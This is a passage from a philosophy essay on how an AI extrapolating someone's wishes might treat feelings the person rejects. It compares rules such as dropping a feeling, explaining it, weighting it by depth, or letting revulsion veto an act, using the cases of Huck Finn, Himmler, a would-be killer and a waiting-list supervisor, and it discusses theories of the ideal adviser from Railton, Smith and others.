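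Hutton allows for this, saying that checking emotions against beliefs won't help people raised in a thoroughly bad moral ideology. The exception should presumably cover shame too, since the same upbringing produces it. But neither Huck nor anyone else in his position has any way of knowing that they are an exception.

### Four ways to treat a rejected feeling

An AI extrapolating someone's wishes would have to decide how to treat the feelings that person rejects. It could drop them, as Yudkowsky's AI drops Fred's hatred of Steve. It could try to explain a feeling before deciding whether to dismiss it, or weigh it by how deep it is. Or it could follow the person's principles but refuse to carry out any act that strongly revolts him.

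The table shows how each rule does when the feeling is Huck's sympathy, Himmler's pity (assuming Bennett is right that he felt some), Fred's hatred, and a supervisor's wish to move Sheri Summers up the waiting list even though the supervisor thinks this is unfair. "Right" means that Jim stays free, Himmler doesn't have anyone killed, Steve lives, and the needier children go first.

| | Huck | Himmler | Fred | Waiting list |
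|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Explain it first | Probably right | Uncertain | Right | Right |
| Weight it by depth | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Probably right |
| Let revulsion block the act | Right | Right if the pity is strong enough | Right | Depends on what counts as an act |

Discarding the feelings a person rejects works for Fred and the supervisor because they have good principles, but it fails for Huck and Himmler, who have bad ones. The rule can never do better than the person's own judgment, so it doesn't help the people who most need correcting.

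Explaining a feeling means finding out what it responds to. An AI with a good model of someone's mind could do that by varying the circumstances in the model. If the supervisor had interviewed a different child, she would have wanted to help that child instead, so her feeling depends on whom she has heard and not on who needs help most. This test doesn't settle the matter, though, because Huck's sympathy also depends on acquaintance. If he had travelled with another runaway, he would probably have protected that one.

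The two cases differ once the AI corrects for this, as Hume recommends, by imagining that the person knows everyone involved equally well. The supervisor would then feel for all the children on the list and have no reason to put Sheri ahead of those in greater need. Huck would still feel for Jim, but also for Jim's children and the five people who escaped that night, so he would have more people to protect. He might feel for Miss Watson too, but she stands to lose some property, while Jim stands to lose his freedom.

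Fred's hatred has no such explanation. His story about stopping a man who hurts people was only an excuse, and nothing about Steve would make anyone else want him dead.

A feeling can be evidence even if the person can't explain it. Ferrin (2016), in *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, imagines a girl asking her grandparents whether a war is justified. Her grandfather says no and lists his reasons, while her grandmother says only that it is wrong and can't say why. Ferrin argues that judgments like the grandmother's can be good if they come from values she has picked up without thinking about them. The grandmother might just as easily have picked up a prejudice, so an AI should look for what explains her judgment instead of trusting or dismissing it because she can't explain it.

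The AI should also explain why someone holds the principle. Huck believes that Jim is property because everyone around him does, and many of them own slaves. If the AI looked for explanations only of feelings, it would give Huck's upbringing the benefit of the doubt.

Himmler is a harder case. If he pitied his victims, it was because they were suffering, which he already knew. He told his generals that the killing was necessary for Germany, so he had an answer for anyone who cited his pity as a reason against it. The AI would have to judge whether that answer was any good, and explaining his pity wouldn't settle that. If Arendt is right that the killers learned to pity themselves, there might also be very little pity for the victims left to explain.

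The AI could instead tell Himmler or Huck about the conflict and predict what he would then ask for. Arbital suggests something like this for people whose preferences go in a circle, such as someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If the prediction varies wildly with how the AI explains the problem, the AI should fall back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose the topping. Huck would probably answer one way if the AI called his feeling weakness and another if it called it loyalty to a friend. The obvious fallback would be to let Huck choose for himself, but Jim would have to live with the choice.

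Depth is a good guide for Huck, who will risk hell for Jim, but not for Himmler, whose devotion to his cause was deeper than his pity. Fred's hatred may also go deeper than his wish to be rid of it, at least until he has grown up further. The supervisor's feeling comes from one interview and is probably shallow, but if Sheri's father ran the list, his concern for her would be as deep as anyone's, and he would move her straight to the top.

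### A veto for revulsion

A rule that lets revulsion block an act is attractive because it can only prevent acts. Fred's hatred urges him to act, so under this rule it could never get Steve killed. Huck's inability to get the words out would be enough to protect Jim, and nobody would have to work out whether Huck's sympathy was deep or what it was responding to.

But a veto also stops good acts that people find upsetting. The mother in Bennett's essay would keep her screaming child from the doctor. Soldiers as horrified as Owen would have had to leave the war, whichever side they were on. A man who believes in equality but can't stand the sight of gay couples could have the AI prevent their weddings. The rule might let revulsion block only acts done to the person who feels it or to someone on whose behalf he feels it. The weddings could then go ahead, but the sick child would still not see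 a doctor.

The veto also fails when people don't see the harm. The policemen who sickened at shooting people in Józefów were relieved when they only had to put people on trains. An AI that acted on people's behalf would put them even further from the results, and Himmler might have felt no nausea if he could just have asked for the killing to be done. To use revulsion as a safeguard, the AI would have to predict how people would react if they watched what it was about to do for them. Owen wanted much the same for the people who quoted Horace to children. He imagined those people walking behind the wagon that carried the dying man.

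### What an ideal adviser would still feel

Even if the AI shows people everything, it still has to decide which version of each person to show it to, because someone who has changed a great deal may not react as she would have before. Philosophers have met this problem in theories that define what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, by what an improved version of her would want for her.

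In Peter Railton's version, the improved self is fully and *vividly* informed and makes no errors of reasoning. The word "vividly" may matter a lot for Jim, because an adviser who could recite every fact about a slave's life but felt nothing about any of them would arguably not be vividly informed. If so, Huck's adviser has to keep enough sympathy to appreciate what he knows. A critic could answer that imagination is enough, since a good novelist can picture a grief she doesn't share, but picturing Jim's grief is not much use to Jim unless the adviser also cares about it.

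Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubted that one person could be informed in this way about very different lives, because how someone takes in an experience depends on what she is like and what else she has been through. If Huck knew both what it is like to own people with an easy conscience and what it is like to be Jim's friend, he might not be able to hold both in mind as they seemed at the time. Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be many equally reasonable ways to idealise a person, leading to different values, with nothing about the person to settle which is correct. In Huck's case, the advice may depend on whether the AI first teaches him about slavery or first removes his sympathy.

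Michael Smith's theory might seem to avoid the problem, because the adviser doesn't have to share the feelings of the person he advises. Smith imagines a man who has just lost badly at squash and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If the man were calm and rational, he would shake his opponent's hand. But his calm self would advise the actual man, who is furious and likely to lose control, to leave at once. The adviser treats the anger as a fact about the situation, and he gives better advice because he doesn't feel it.

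With Huck, the same method could be worse than ignoring his sympathy. An adviser who no longer cared about Jim would still know that Huck loses his nerve when he has to speak, so he would tell Huck to avoid the men in the skiff and write to Miss Watson instead.
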